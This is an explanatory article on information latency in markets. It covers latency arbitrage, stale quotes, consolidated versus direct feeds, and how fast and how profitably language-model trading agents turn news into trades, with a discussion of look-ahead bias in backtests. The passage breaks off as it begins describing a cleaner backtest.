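# AI agents and information latency: who profits from getting information first, and how access could be kept fair

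## What is information latency, and what kinds of head start does it give?

Information latency is the delay between the moment information exists or is released and the moment a given party can act on it. The delay varies widely between parties. News of an interest-rate decision reaches a trading firm's servers in a fraction of a second, a reader of financial news in a few minutes, and a pension saver perhaps that evening. A party's head start is how much sooner it can act on a piece of information than others can. In a market, a head start can earn money because someone who knows that a share has become more valuable can buy it from someone who does not know yet.

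Traders competed to get information first long before computers. Merchants paid couriers to outrun the ordinary post, and in 1850 Paul Julius Reuter, who later founded the news agency, used pigeons to carry share prices across a gap in the telegraph line between Brussels and Aachen. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions, but electronic markets then displaced them. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that firms had gone from measuring their reaction times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) a decade earlier to microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) divides the change into three waves: electronic order handling, then high-frequency trading, in which firms compete on these reaction times,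 and now software agents built on language models.

### From announcement to trade

When a company reports its quarterly earnings, its staff write the announcement and send it to a newswire, which holds the text until the agreed time and then releases it. The text travels over data lines to subscribers, websites and phones. A person or a program reads it, compares the profit with what investors expected, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Any order goes to the exchange, which fills it if somebody on the other side has offered an acceptable price.

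There are seven steps between an announcement and a trade: the text is written, released, delivered and read, then a trader decides what to do, places an order and has it filled. Each step takes time, but the amounts vary widely. A finished text may wait minutes or hours for its release. Getting from a decision to a filled order takes millionths of a second for a firm with machines in the exchange's building, and many seconds for someone using a phone.

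Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, measured how quickly trading followed the release of Apple's results on 30 July 2020. The first trades came 15 milliseconds after the announcement, too soon for a person to have read any of it, and more than 800 had taken place within the first second. Trading then died down for a few seconds before picking up again around when slower intermediaries were likely to enter.

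To estimate what those seconds were worth, they also tested a simple rule on 50 heavily traded US stocks between 2008 and 2020. The rule bought or sold according to how far earnings differed from forecasts. At the prices on offer after the announcement, it returned 0.72% per trade. Waiting five seconds cut the return to 0.41%, and after longer waits the average return was no longer distinguishable from zero. From 2016 to 2020, the rule earned no reliable return at those prices even without a wait, which suggests that faster traders had already moved the prices.

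*Exact Phase-Type Point Processes for Certified Measurement and Prediction of Event Streams* (2026) measured how currencies, gold, a US share index and two cryptocurrencies responded to scheduled economic news between January 2022 and August 2026. For releases with a clear effect, such as US inflation and employment figures, half of the direct reaction was typically over in 1.1 seconds. But each price move tends to set off others, and it took between 5 and 11 minutes for 90% of the extra activity to occur. A trader who arrives after a minute finds the market still busy, but most of the direct response to the news has already happened.

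### Four kinds of head start

**Early access** means seeing information before it is published. A printer who typesets Thursday's advertisements for flats on Wednesday evening can ring a landlord before any reader does. The lead usually lasts minutes or hours, the time a finished document waits to be published. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2015), charged 32 defendants over a scheme in which hackers allegedly broke into newswires, stole hundreds of earnings announcements and passed them to traders, who made more than $100 million. On 1 May 2013, a newswire held one company's profit warning for 36 minutes before publishing it. According to the complaint, the traders began betting against the shares 10 minutes after the newswire received the warning and made $511,000 when the price fell.

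Early access concerns non-public information, while the other three kinds of head start begin only once the information is public. The line between public and non-public is not always sharp. On 26 November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, planned to publish its forecast after the chancellor's Budget speech. *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (OBR, 2025) acknowledges that the OBR inadvertently made the document accessible too early. According to a BBC (2025) timeline, the web developer began uploading the files at 11:30, and at 11:35 somebody reached the document by guessing its web address, which followed the pattern of earlier ones. There had been 44 failed attempts on that address since 5:16 that morning. Reuters sent out an alert with figures from the document at 11:41, and the chancellor finished speaking at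 13:38. The first successful access therefore came about two hours before the planned release and six minutes before Reuters' subscribers received the figures. The document could be opened without a password although the OBR had not yet published it, and disclosure rules determine whether such a document counts as public in law.

**Faster delivery** means receiving published information sooner than others do. For example, someone watching a football match through an aerial sees a goal half a minute before a neighbour whose internet stream runs that far behind. In finance, the head start ranges from tens of seconds down to microseconds. The SEC runs an electronic system through which company executives, among others, report trades in their own company's shares. Research by Jonathan Rogers, Douglas Skinner and Sarah Zechman, summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #31*, found that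 prices and trading volume began to move 30 seconds before these reports appeared on the SEC's website. Paying subscribers had received them first. Fortune (2014) reported that the subscription cost about $1,500 a month and that the lag could be as short as 10 seconds, which is still a long time for a computer. The SEC has since modified the system so that filings reach the public website before the subscriber feed. At the short end of the range, firms pay for microwave links between trading centres because the signal arrives slightly sooner than through a cable.

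**Faster reading** means working out sooner what published information means. When a German station announces a change of platform, the passengers who speak German get the seats. A program can pull an expected number out of a standard table in milliseconds, a language model needs about a second or more for a passage of prose, and people need minutes for a long document. The OBR's forecast was 203 pages long, but BBC journalists reported nearly the whole Budget in well under an hour, before the chancellor stood up. They said weeks of official briefing had made the search easier because they knew which announcements to look for. Preparation also shortens reading time for machines, because a program that already holds the forecast for a figure only has to compare two numbers.

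**Faster action** means getting an order or offer in sooner once the decision is made. If two fans both know that concert tickets go on sale at ten, the one with a saved payment card gets through the checkout first. On an exchange, the scale is microseconds or less. *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), a technical presentation by the Frankfurt exchange operator Deutsche Börse, reports the time between the exchange's timestamp on outgoing market data and its timestamp on an order sent in reply for its derivatives market, Eurex. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds of that time. In the busiest products, about ten firms have total times under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines add less than 43. Cable length matters at that speed, so Deutsche Börse keeps the lengths of all firms' connections within 35 centimetres of one another, a difference of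 1.75 nanoseconds.

### The order book and the stale quote

Every head start in a market comes at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade, and on a modern exchange that is often a market maker: a trader who posts prices to buy and to sell and earns the difference. The exchange keeps everyone's posted prices in an order book. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares on offer or wanted |
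|---|---|---|
| Selling | $100.04 | 800 |
| Selling | $100.02 | 500 |
| Buying | $99.98 | 500 |
| Buying | $99.96 | 700 |

Anyone who wants to buy at once pays $100.02, and anyone who wants to sell at once gets $99.98. The four-cent gap is the spread. An order to buy 600 shares would use up the 500 at $100.02 and take another 100 at $100.04. If two traders have posted the same price, the exchange fills the earlier order first.

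Suppose a share is worth $100.00 based on all public information, and one market maker posts both the best buying price, $99.98, and the best selling price, $100.02. The market maker earns two cents on each share it buys or sells. Now the company announces a large contract, and the share is worth $100.10. The offer to sell at $100.02 is now a stale quote, a posted price that no longer reflects public information and that its owner has not yet withdrawn. A trader whose order arrives before the withdrawal buys 500 shares at eight cents per share below their value. The trader gains $40 and the market maker loses $40, which takes 2,000 shares of ordinary business to earn back.

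The market maker cannot tell, when an order arrives, whether the sender knows something. Aldridge traces the standard treatment of this difficulty to Glosten and Milgrom, who in 1985 described a dealer who expects some customers to be better informed and sets the spread to cover the losses. A stripped-down version fits in a line. Let *p* be the fraction of shares that better-informed customers trade, *J* the size of the price change they know about, and *s* half the spread. The market maker earns *s* on each ordinary share and loses *J* − *s* on each of the others, and so breaks even when

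(1 − *p*) × *s* = *p* × (*J* − *s*), which simplifies to *s* = *p* × *J*.

If the price changes by ten cents and one share in five goes to informed customers, half the spread is two cents, as in the book above. If three shares in ten go to informed customers, half the spread has to be three cents. The full spread then widens from four cents to six, and every customer pays it, including those who never trade on news.

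The arithmetic is the same whether the better-informed customer stole a press release, spent a month studying the company, or merely reacted faster to public news. Aquilina and colleagues contrast the private information of the classic models, which some traders have and others lack, with public signals that many traders see at essentially the same moment. Public signals can still give one trader an advantage because an exchange handles messages one at a time. Suppose the market maker and ten rivals see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its quote, each rival sends one to buy at it, and the withdrawal arrives first about one time in eleven. Profiting from stale quotes in this way is called latency arbitrage. In London Stock Exchange data from autumn 2015, Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner of such a race most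 often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

### AI agents and high-frequency algorithms

The programs that win these races are usually fixed code, and the fastest run on chips whose circuits a firm has configured for that single task. They take in numbers in a known format, make a few comparisons and send an order, without doing anything like understanding an announcement. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, gives the record as 13.9 nanoseconds between the last bit of market data that a decision needs and the first bit of the order. According to Deutsche Börse, the fastest firms on Eurex start sending a reply as the first bits of market data arrive, and read the rest while the reply is leaving. If the data turn out to be uninteresting, they redirect the reply, while still sending it, to an address where the exchange discards it.

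An AI agent, by contrast, is a program built on a language model or other learned model that reads, decides and acts with little or no human approval of each step. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides them into four parts. One part takes in market data, text or charts, another stores past experience, a third reasons about what to do, and the last turns the conclusion into orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) defines a trading agent more narrowly, as one that combines varied market inputs with a language model's reasoning and produces both trades and written reasons for them. Such an agent can handle a sentence that no programmer anticipated, such as a hint in the ninth paragraph of a document that a factory will close.

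That flexibility makes agents slower. *Exstill* cites a simulated trading benchmark in which a mid-sized language model took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision. Even the fastest of those times is about 50 million times the hardware record. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-driven analysts debate before a trade. It needed more than 240 seconds in its fastest configuration, while high-frequency trading, in the same comparison, reacts in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. TradingAgents is a research design that was not built for speed, so its time is weak evidence of how fast a commercial agent could be.

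AI agents therefore have a natural advantage in reading quickly, while high-frequency algorithms have one in acting quickly. A language model at these speeds could not have joined the trades made 15 milliseconds after Apple's results came out. After an inflation figure is released, an agent that decides in one second would send its order with about half of the market's direct reaction still to come. An agent that deliberates for four minutes would be trading on the after-effects of that reaction.

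## How does a lead of microseconds become profit?

The winner of a single race for a stale quote often earns no more than a few pounds. These profits add up over many races, because one can start whenever public news moves a price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) sets out the standard model of these races, which shows how much the winners earn in total and who pays for it.

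The news is often a price change in another market rather than an announcement. When futures on the S&P 500 share index jump in Chicago, funds in New York that hold the same 500 shares become more valuable too, so their posted prices are out of date. Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate by Budish and colleagues that trading on this one price gap is worth about $75 million a year. The gap can be exploited because the futures price takes time to reach other markets. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026), a signal travelling at the speed of light needs at least 3,940 microseconds to get from the futures exchange near Chicago to the share exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, and a signal through optical fibre needs about 5,900. Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light, so a firm with a microwave link can be nearly two milliseconds ahead of a firm that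 relies on fibre.

### The model, step by step

Budish and colleagues start with one share and several equally fast trading firms. One firm acts as market maker and the others wait. Investors and news then arrive at random times. The investors want to trade for their own reasons, such as investing savings, and each pays half the spread to trade immediately. The news changes the share's value, and every firm sees it at the same moment.

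Because the exchange handles messages one at a time, news starts a race between the market maker's withdrawal and its rivals' orders. With four equally fast firms, the withdrawal wins one time in four. The spread settles where

*I* × *s* = *M* × *G*.

On the left, *I* is the number of investor trades a minute and *s* is half the spread, so their product is what investors pay each minute to trade immediately. On the right, *M* is the number of times a minute that news makes the value jump, and *G* is the expected gain per jump from trading against a stale quote. If every jump has the same size *J*, that gain is *J* − *s*, because the winner trades at a price half a spread away from the old value. A jump smaller than half the spread starts no race, so its gain is zero.

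Suppose news moves a share's value by 10 cents once a minute, and four investors a minute each trade one share. Then 4 × *s* = 1 × (10 − *s*), so the half-spread *s* is 2 cents. Investors pay 8 cents a minute in total. The stale quote is also worth 8 cents a minute, either as a gain to the rival that trades against it or as a loss that the market maker avoids by withdrawing it in time.

Competition between the firms holds the half-spread at 2 cents. With four firms, the market maker collects 8 cents a minute from investors and loses three races in four at 8 cents each, which leaves it 2 cents a minute. Each of its three rivals wins one race in four and also makes 2 cents a minute, so no firm would gain by changing roles. At a half-spread of 3 cents, the market maker would make 6.75 cents a minute and each rival only 1.75, so a rival would offer investors a slightly better price and take over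 as market maker. At 1 cent, the market maker would lose 2.75 cents a minute and would do better to stop quoting and race.

A market maker with slow machines would charge the same spread. It would lose every race but break even, taking in 8 cents a minute and paying out 8 cents. Aquilina and colleagues derive this result in an extension of the model. It matters in practice because slower firms post most of the quotes that the fastest firms race for.

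Investors pay more to trade shares that have frequent news and few ordinary trades. In the example, half the spread would rise to 3.3 cents if news came twice a minute. If, instead, eight investors a minute traded rather than four, it would fall to 1.1 cents. A fuller version of the equation adds private information, which also costs the market maker money. Traders do not race for this information, so ending the races would not end that cost.

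### Why competition does not shrink the prize

The equation does not include the number of firms, so more firms divide the same 8 cents into smaller shares, as the following figures in cents a minute show.

| Firms | Market maker's income from investors | Market maker's losses in races | Left for the market maker | Gain of each rival | Total for all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
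| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Faster machines do not reduce the total either. If every firm halves its reaction time, news still moves the value by 10 cents once a minute, and the firm whose message arrives first still takes the gain. Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in exchange data, where competition had raised the speed a firm needed to capture the opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

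Each firm still has a reason to buy speed. Suppose two firms split the 8 cents evenly, and a faster connection costs 3 cents a minute. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps 5 cents after paying for the connection, while its rival gets nothing. So the rival buys one too. They split the races evenly again, and each now keeps 1 cent instead of 4. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. New firms also have a reason to enter as long as their share of the prize exceeds the cost of the equipment. At a cost of 1 cent a minute per firm, eight firms would enter and spend all of the investors' 8 cents on connections, chips and engineers.

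### What the London Stock Exchange's messages revealed

Ordinary market data contain trades and posted prices but not the orders that arrived too late, so a trade won in a race looks like any other. The exchange keeps a record of every message, including failed attempts to trade. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to request these records, and Aquilina and colleagues obtained them for the companies in the FTSE 350 share index. The records cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

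The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same quote, at least one of them by trading, and at least one succeeded while at least one failed. The messages had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to answer a message, and the quickest traders needed another 29 to respond, so the window was usually about 200 microseconds. The researchers capped it at 500.

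The average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been about four a day. Across all 350 companies there were roughly 71,000 races a day, and the winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost, because orders enter through several gateways and some process messages slightly faster than others. All the races in a typical large share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading by value.

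Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses in races. They did about 80% of the trading against quotes in races but had posted only 42% of those quotes. Orders to trade won 90% of races and withdrawals won 10%. The model gives withdrawals a larger share when a handful of firms are equally fast. The difference arises mainly because slower firms, outside the top six, had posted most of the quotes and seldom tried to withdraw them in time. They tried in fewer than 8% of the races over their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the slower firms usually learned of the trade from the exchange before they worked out that their quote was stale.

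An average race was worth about £2, or roughly half a tick (the smallest step by which the price can change). Although the head start lasted microseconds, the profit took seconds to appear. In the largest shares, the average gain was 0.08 ticks one millisecond after the race and 0.48 ticks after ten seconds, measured against the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Of the races that showed a gain or loss after one second, about 70% were profitable. By comparison, the chief executive of Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, has said that 51% to 52% of its trades make money.

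Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of all trading. As a share of trading outside races, they came to 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence for an investor who buys £10,000 of shares. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about such a sum, but that it matters to large investors. After allowing for later price movements, market makers earned 0.23 basis points on trades outside races and lost 1.83 on trades in them.

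Aquilina and colleagues estimated that investors would save 17% if there were no races. They divided the 0.53 basis points by the half-spread that investors paid outside races, which was a little over 3 basis points. This assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors, as it does in the model. The estimate also depends heavily on the time window used to define a race. The saving is 7% if only messages within 50 microseconds of each other count as a race, and 42% if the window is three milliseconds. A narrow window leaves out firms that race with less advanced equipment, while a wide one can include traders who were reacting to an earlier order.

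Aquilina and colleagues estimate race profits at about £60 million a year for British shares. Assuming that profits are related to trading volume in the same way elsewhere, they estimate about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for different time windows. Futures, government bonds and currencies would add to the total. The worldwide estimate is much less certain than the British one because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange to markets with different rules and traders.

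Later research has added some evidence, but in November 2026 Borrill still relied on the 2015 London data for the size of the races. Borrill cites a 2023 study by Aquilina, Foley, O'Neill and Ruf of British dark pools, which are venues that hide orders until they trade. When dark pools used out-of-date prices from other venues, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side 96% to 99% of the time. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, used more than a year of data on one futures contract on CME, the Chicago exchange. The exchange's central computer often processed successive transactions less than a microsecond apart, and Maciejewski's own software needed about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book. These are measurements of timing, so they don't show who won or how much winning was worth.

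Machines have become faster since 2015. The quickest response in the London data took 29 microseconds, while the fastest firms on Eurex needed less than 3 a decade later. Under the model, this speedup would not make the old profit estimates too high or too low. Trading volume matters more, and in London it accounted for 81% of the day-to-day variation in race profits. For 2020, a year of unusually heavy trading, Aquilina and colleagues raised their worldwide estimate to $7 billion.

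### Direct feeds and the consolidated feed

Much of the public argument about speed concerns faster delivery of prices in the United States, where shares trade on 17 exchanges. Each exchange reports its best prices to one of two central processors, which work out the best buying and selling prices in the country and publish them in a feed called the consolidated feed. Exchanges also sell their price data directly to subscribers, who can use these direct feeds to work out the national best prices before the processors publish them. This head start is valuable because brokers generally have to fill orders at the national best price or a better one, and many trading venues base their own prices on it.

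*How rigged are stock markets?* (Bartlett and McCrary, 2019) gives an example. The best buying price for a share is $161.11, the best selling price is $161.15, and a large investor has an order in a dark pool to buy at the midpoint, $161.13. The best selling price on an exchange then falls to $161.12. A trader with a direct feed sells to the investor at the old midpoint, buys at $161.12 on the exchange, and makes one cent a share without risk. The investor has paid 1.5 cents a share more than the new midpoint of $161.115.

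Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* (2014) popularised the idea that such differences in speed rig the market. Bartlett and McCrary measured how much this type of trade could earn, using trades in the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index between August 2015 and June 2016. On average, the processors handled a new quote 1,128 microseconds after the exchange recorded it, so the published best price fell behind the true one 10,133 times a day across the 30 shares. But few trades happened in those moments, and for 97% of the trades at the published prices, weighted by size, a feed with no delay would have given the same price. A trader who picked off every stale quote in the sample, which covered $3.7 trillion of trades, would have made at most $14.4 million before the cost of closing the positions.

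Investors who traded immediately even gained from the delay, by an average of 0.02 cents a share. Bartlett and McCrary attribute the gain to runs of buying orders, which push the price up while buyers who arrive late in the run still get the old, lower price.

*Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2020) reports a larger effect in the Dow Jones shares. About 22% of trades took place while the direct and consolidated feeds disagreed, with an opportunity cost of more than $160 million. This total is not directly comparable with the $14.4 million, which is Bartlett and McCrary's estimate of what a fast trader could have earned from stale quotes. The $160 million is a cost to traders and makes no allowance for offsetting events during the day. For the whole US share market, Bartlett and McCrary estimated that traders could have made at most about $230 million to $300 million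 a year by trading against stale consolidated prices.

Even the top of that range is much smaller than the $5 billion estimate for all races worldwide, and the difference comes from who is racing. London had no American-style national best price, and the leading firms there were competing to reach a single exchange. A faster consolidated feed would help the investor in the dark pool, but it would not stop several firms with equally good data from racing for the same quote. Bartlett and McCrary caution that their results do not rule out the races that Budish and colleagues describe. Their data also do not show whether the feed gap was more profitable before mid-2015. According to Borrill, the consolidated feed has become faster since their study, and one of the bodies that run it now publishes its delays.

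### Can distant exchanges share one current price?

Some gap will remain however fast the feed becomes. Borrill argues that exchanges in different places have no single "current" price to publish. Most US share exchanges match their orders in three New Jersey towns up to 56 kilometres apart, a distance light takes 186 microseconds to cross. Suppose the best buying price rises at the exchange in Mahwah and, 100 microseconds later, falls at the one in Carteret. A trader in Mahwah learns of the rise first while a trader in Carteret learns of the fall first, so for a short time they have different national best prices and neither is mistaken. Borrill adds that under special relativity observers in motion can disagree about which of two such events came first, though the practical problem exists even when nobody is moving.

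People can usually ignore the time a signal takes to travel. Borrill compares the time a trader needs to decide with the time a signal needs to cross the market. On an old trading floor, people reacted in a few tenths of a second and light crossed the pit in less than a millionth of a second, so everyone effectively saw events at the same time. Someone at a screen on the other side of the country still takes around ten times as long to react as the signal takes to arrive. The fastest machines in New Jersey react in far less time than the signal takes to arrive, so a firm's location largely determines whether it is first.

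Borrill also disputes the importance of Bartlett and McCrary's 97% figure, because their benchmark of a feed with no delay depends on a convention about what counts as the same time. That is a fair point about the definition, but an investor's loss depends on how often and how far the prices differ, and by that standard the measured gap was small. Borrill accepts the national best price as a useful approximation and suggests publishing it with the age of each quote behind it. The price may lose much of its legal force, because in June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, which requires trading venues to prevent trades at prices worse than the protected quotes on other venues.

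### How automation narrowed spreads while races added to them

Trading became much cheaper as machines took over from people, even though races make it more expensive. Aldridge's survey cites early research finding that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Another study it covers found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. Aquilina and colleagues also accept that the move to electronic markets reduced overall trading costs.

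These results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The research on automation compares electronic trading with the human trading it replaced, while the 17% estimate compares electronic markets with and without races. Suppose a market maker on a trading floor needed a half-spread of 6 cents to cover wages and the risk of updating its prices slowly, and automation cut this to the 2 cents of the worked example. Investors would save 4 cents a share. The other 2 cents would still come entirely from races, and an exchange that ended them, for instance by filling orders together in short batches, could save investors that money as well.

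Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to the studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite. By 2015, when they observed the races in London, firms were competing over microseconds. The earlier savings are therefore good evidence that replacing people with machines made trading cheaper, but weak evidence that each later gain in speed did.

High-frequency trading firms also run different kinds of business. Among the six leading firms in London, two posted 31% of the quotes that traders took in races and made 61% of the successful withdrawals, so market making was a large part of what they did. The other four posted only 11% of the quotes but did 57% of the taking. A study that averages over all automated traders combines firms that mainly supply prices with firms that mainly trade against them, so it can find narrower spreads even while the second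 group adds to investors' costs.

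## How fast can AI agents turn news into trades, and do they profit?

An AI agent takes from less than a second to several minutes to turn news into an order. That is too slow for races to trade on stale quotes. An agent could still profit from news that takes longer to understand, but there is little evidence so far that agents do. In tests from November 2026, agents trading shares of large US companies on news did no better than simple strategies. But those agents waited for the next market opening to trade, so the tests do not rule out profits for an agent that acts within seconds.

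### Where an agent's time goes

An agent first fetches the news from a data feed or a website. Its language model then reads the text and writes a response, a step called inference. Many agents also call tools, such as a program that looks up past prices, and wait for each result. When several agents work together, they exchange messages before one decides. Finally, the agent sends an order to a broker or an exchange.

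Inference often takes longest because a language model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Suppose a model takes half a second to read a headline and then writes 100 tokens a second. If it answers with the single word "buy", the decision takes about half a second. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes 10.5 seconds, and if four agents do this one after another, it takes 42 seconds. The speed of order entry decides many races between high-frequency firms, but it hardly matters here because even a tenth of a second would add only about 1% to the 10.5 seconds.

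Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems. All 15 lose time to inference and to fetching data or calling outside services, and 10 also lose time to messages between agents. One of them, TradingAgents, took a median of more than four minutes over five complete runs. Those runs used the smallest model the software supports and the shortest reasoning, so most users would wait longer. For comparison, Wang and Saxena collected typical reaction times from other research.

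| Kind of trading | Reaction time |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Less than 0.0001 seconds |
| Other algorithmic trading | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| Trading within the day | About 1 second |
| Trading over days or weeks | About 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | More than 240 seconds |

A four-minute delay makes little difference to an investor who plans to hold a share for a year, but it can be costly when prices are moving quickly, because the prices the agent used have changed by the time it trades. An agent that should sell once its losses reach a set limit also has to wait for its model to finish writing. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

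Lopez Lira, in *Can large language models trade*, describes a simulated share market that runs in rounds because language models respond too slowly for it to match their orders in real time. The simulator collects all the orders in a round and clears the market at the end.

### When more thinking pays

A slower agent may still earn more if it makes better decisions. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with HFTBench, a trading simulator that replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices was wide enough to offer a profit, each agent decided whether to trade, and the simulator gave better prices to agents that answered sooner.

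The agents used two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Larger models generally make better decisions but take longer. Kang and colleagues also compressed the models by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits, which makes a model faster but less accurate.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average bits per number | Time per decision (seconds) | Simulated return for the day |
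|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 1.302 | 17.2% |
| 14 | 8 | 0.801 | 23.1% |
| 14 | 7.2 | 0.713 | 26.5% |
| 7 | 16 | 0.619 | −3.3% |
| 7 | 8 | 0.394 | −12.9% |
| 7 | 7.6 | 0.386 | −7.3% |

The larger model earned more at first as compression made it faster. Further compression cut its response time to 0.623 seconds but lowered its return to 12.9%, and beyond that its answers became unusable. The smaller model lost money at every speed, and its slowest version lost the least. These returns are not a reliable guide to real markets, because the test covers two stocks on one day and uses a formula to set how much a faster agent gains. The test does show that speed can add to losses when an agent's decisions are poor.

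In *Agents Are Not Algorithms* (2026), Cheng, Granger and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Royal Bank of Canada placed agents built on frontier models in a simulated market that kept moving while the agents reasoned. The agents received tenders, which are offers to trade a large block of shares at a fixed price for a limited time. Suppose a client offers 10,000 shares at $9.90 while the market price is $10.00. An agent that accepts gains up to 10 cents a share if it can resell the shares quickly, but loses money if the price drops below $9.90 before it has finished selling.

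Cheng and colleagues varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the market moved, and found that whether more reasoning helped overall depended on the market's speed. More reasoning helped the agents choose between tenders and decide under which conditions to trade. But it also took time, so agents were left with shares they had meant to resell and tried to accept tenders that had already expired.

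The researchers also compared the agents with a fixed algorithm that did no reasoning during trading. An agent became competitive with the algorithm when its only task was to judge the tenders, while ordinary code prepared the calculations in advance and resold the shares. Slowness therefore matters less if an agent handles only the decisions that need judgement.

Some of the slowness may also come from training. Most models learn on tasks such as coding, where nothing changes while they reason. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to play the video games Frogger and Snake. One version trained on games that paused while it reasoned. It lost at least 97% of its score when the game updated in the time it took to write 50 tokens instead of 400. Another version trained on games that kept running, under gradually tighter time limits,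 and received new events while it was still reasoning. It lost 18% on tasks it had trained on and 31% on new ones.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) had earlier proposed pairing a fast process that acts with a slow one that plans, without changing the model's training. The pair outscored either process alone as games became harder and faster. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, it coped better with tight time limits than the model that had practised on paused games, but scored well below the model trained against the clock. The results suggest that today's decision times are not a fixed limit, although Frogger is much simpler than a market, where other traders also speed up.

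### Much of the news is already old

Even an agent that decides instantly is late if it reads the wrong source. In *Track or Follow?*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to rate how news items would affect companies' business prospects, on a five-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. They compared 27,556 of these ratings, over 115 weeks, with how the companies' shares moved relative to the market. The companies were among the 100 most heavily traded in the S&P 500.

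The model initially seemed to interpret the news well. Over the day of the event and the next trading day, its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.119 with share returns (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). Correlations with share returns are usually small, and this one was clearly above zero. It was almost as high, at 0.115, for news that appeared after the model's release, so the model had not simply memorised the outcomes.

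But part of the price move had often happened before the article appeared. When Feng and colleagues measured returns from the first trade after publication, the correlation fell to 0.023. Of the earnings articles that reported on a company's filing, 72% came out after the filing. Some articles also described the price move, so a model could agree with the market by repeating what the article said. The researchers had not planned this timing analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

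One trading system used a language model to help choose a portfolio once a week. The model's judgements did not help it rank shares any better than measures that ordinary code could calculate. An agent that reads a company's filing directly would not have to wait for a news article, but it would compete with programs that extract the main figures in milliseconds.

### How a backtest can use tomorrow's news

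Researchers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which applies it to past prices and adds up what it would have earned. A backtest has look-ahead bias if the strategy uses information that nobody had at the time of the trade. With language models, the bias can come from the dates on the news or from what the model memorized in training.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows how matching news to prices by calendar date can create false profits in a backtest. US share trading closes at 16:00, and many companies report results a few minutes later. A headline from 16:05 is then matched with that day's 16:00 price, so the strategy can "buy" at a price from before the news.

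Using headlines from 2026, Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad. The rule earned an average of 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait for the headline and trade at the next opening. Most of the difference came from the 178 headlines published after the market closed, for which the average result fell from a gain of 1.03% to a loss of 0.08%.

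A model can also remember past share price moves. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-sized OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The model may have read about those months during training, so a backtest on 2022 would partly measure its memory.

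In an early test in 2023, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether headlines were good or bad news for companies' share prices. They used headlines from after September 2021, when the model's training data ended, so that it couldn't have memorized what happened next. Its answers helped to predict the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies. Newer models are trained on text from later years, so the period left for such a test differs by model and is often much shorter.

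Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies that tested trading agents in backtests, simulations or live markets. Only 50 reported a chronological split between training and test data, and only 47 stated their trading costs. A reported profit is difficult to trust without these details, though it may still be correct.

### What agents earned in cleaner tests

For a fairer test, Wang backtested the agents on 56 large US companies over three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. The agents saw headlines only after their publication time, made decisions after every fifth trading day and traded at the next opening, with trading costs included. Wang ran each period with real company names and again with disguised names and dates.

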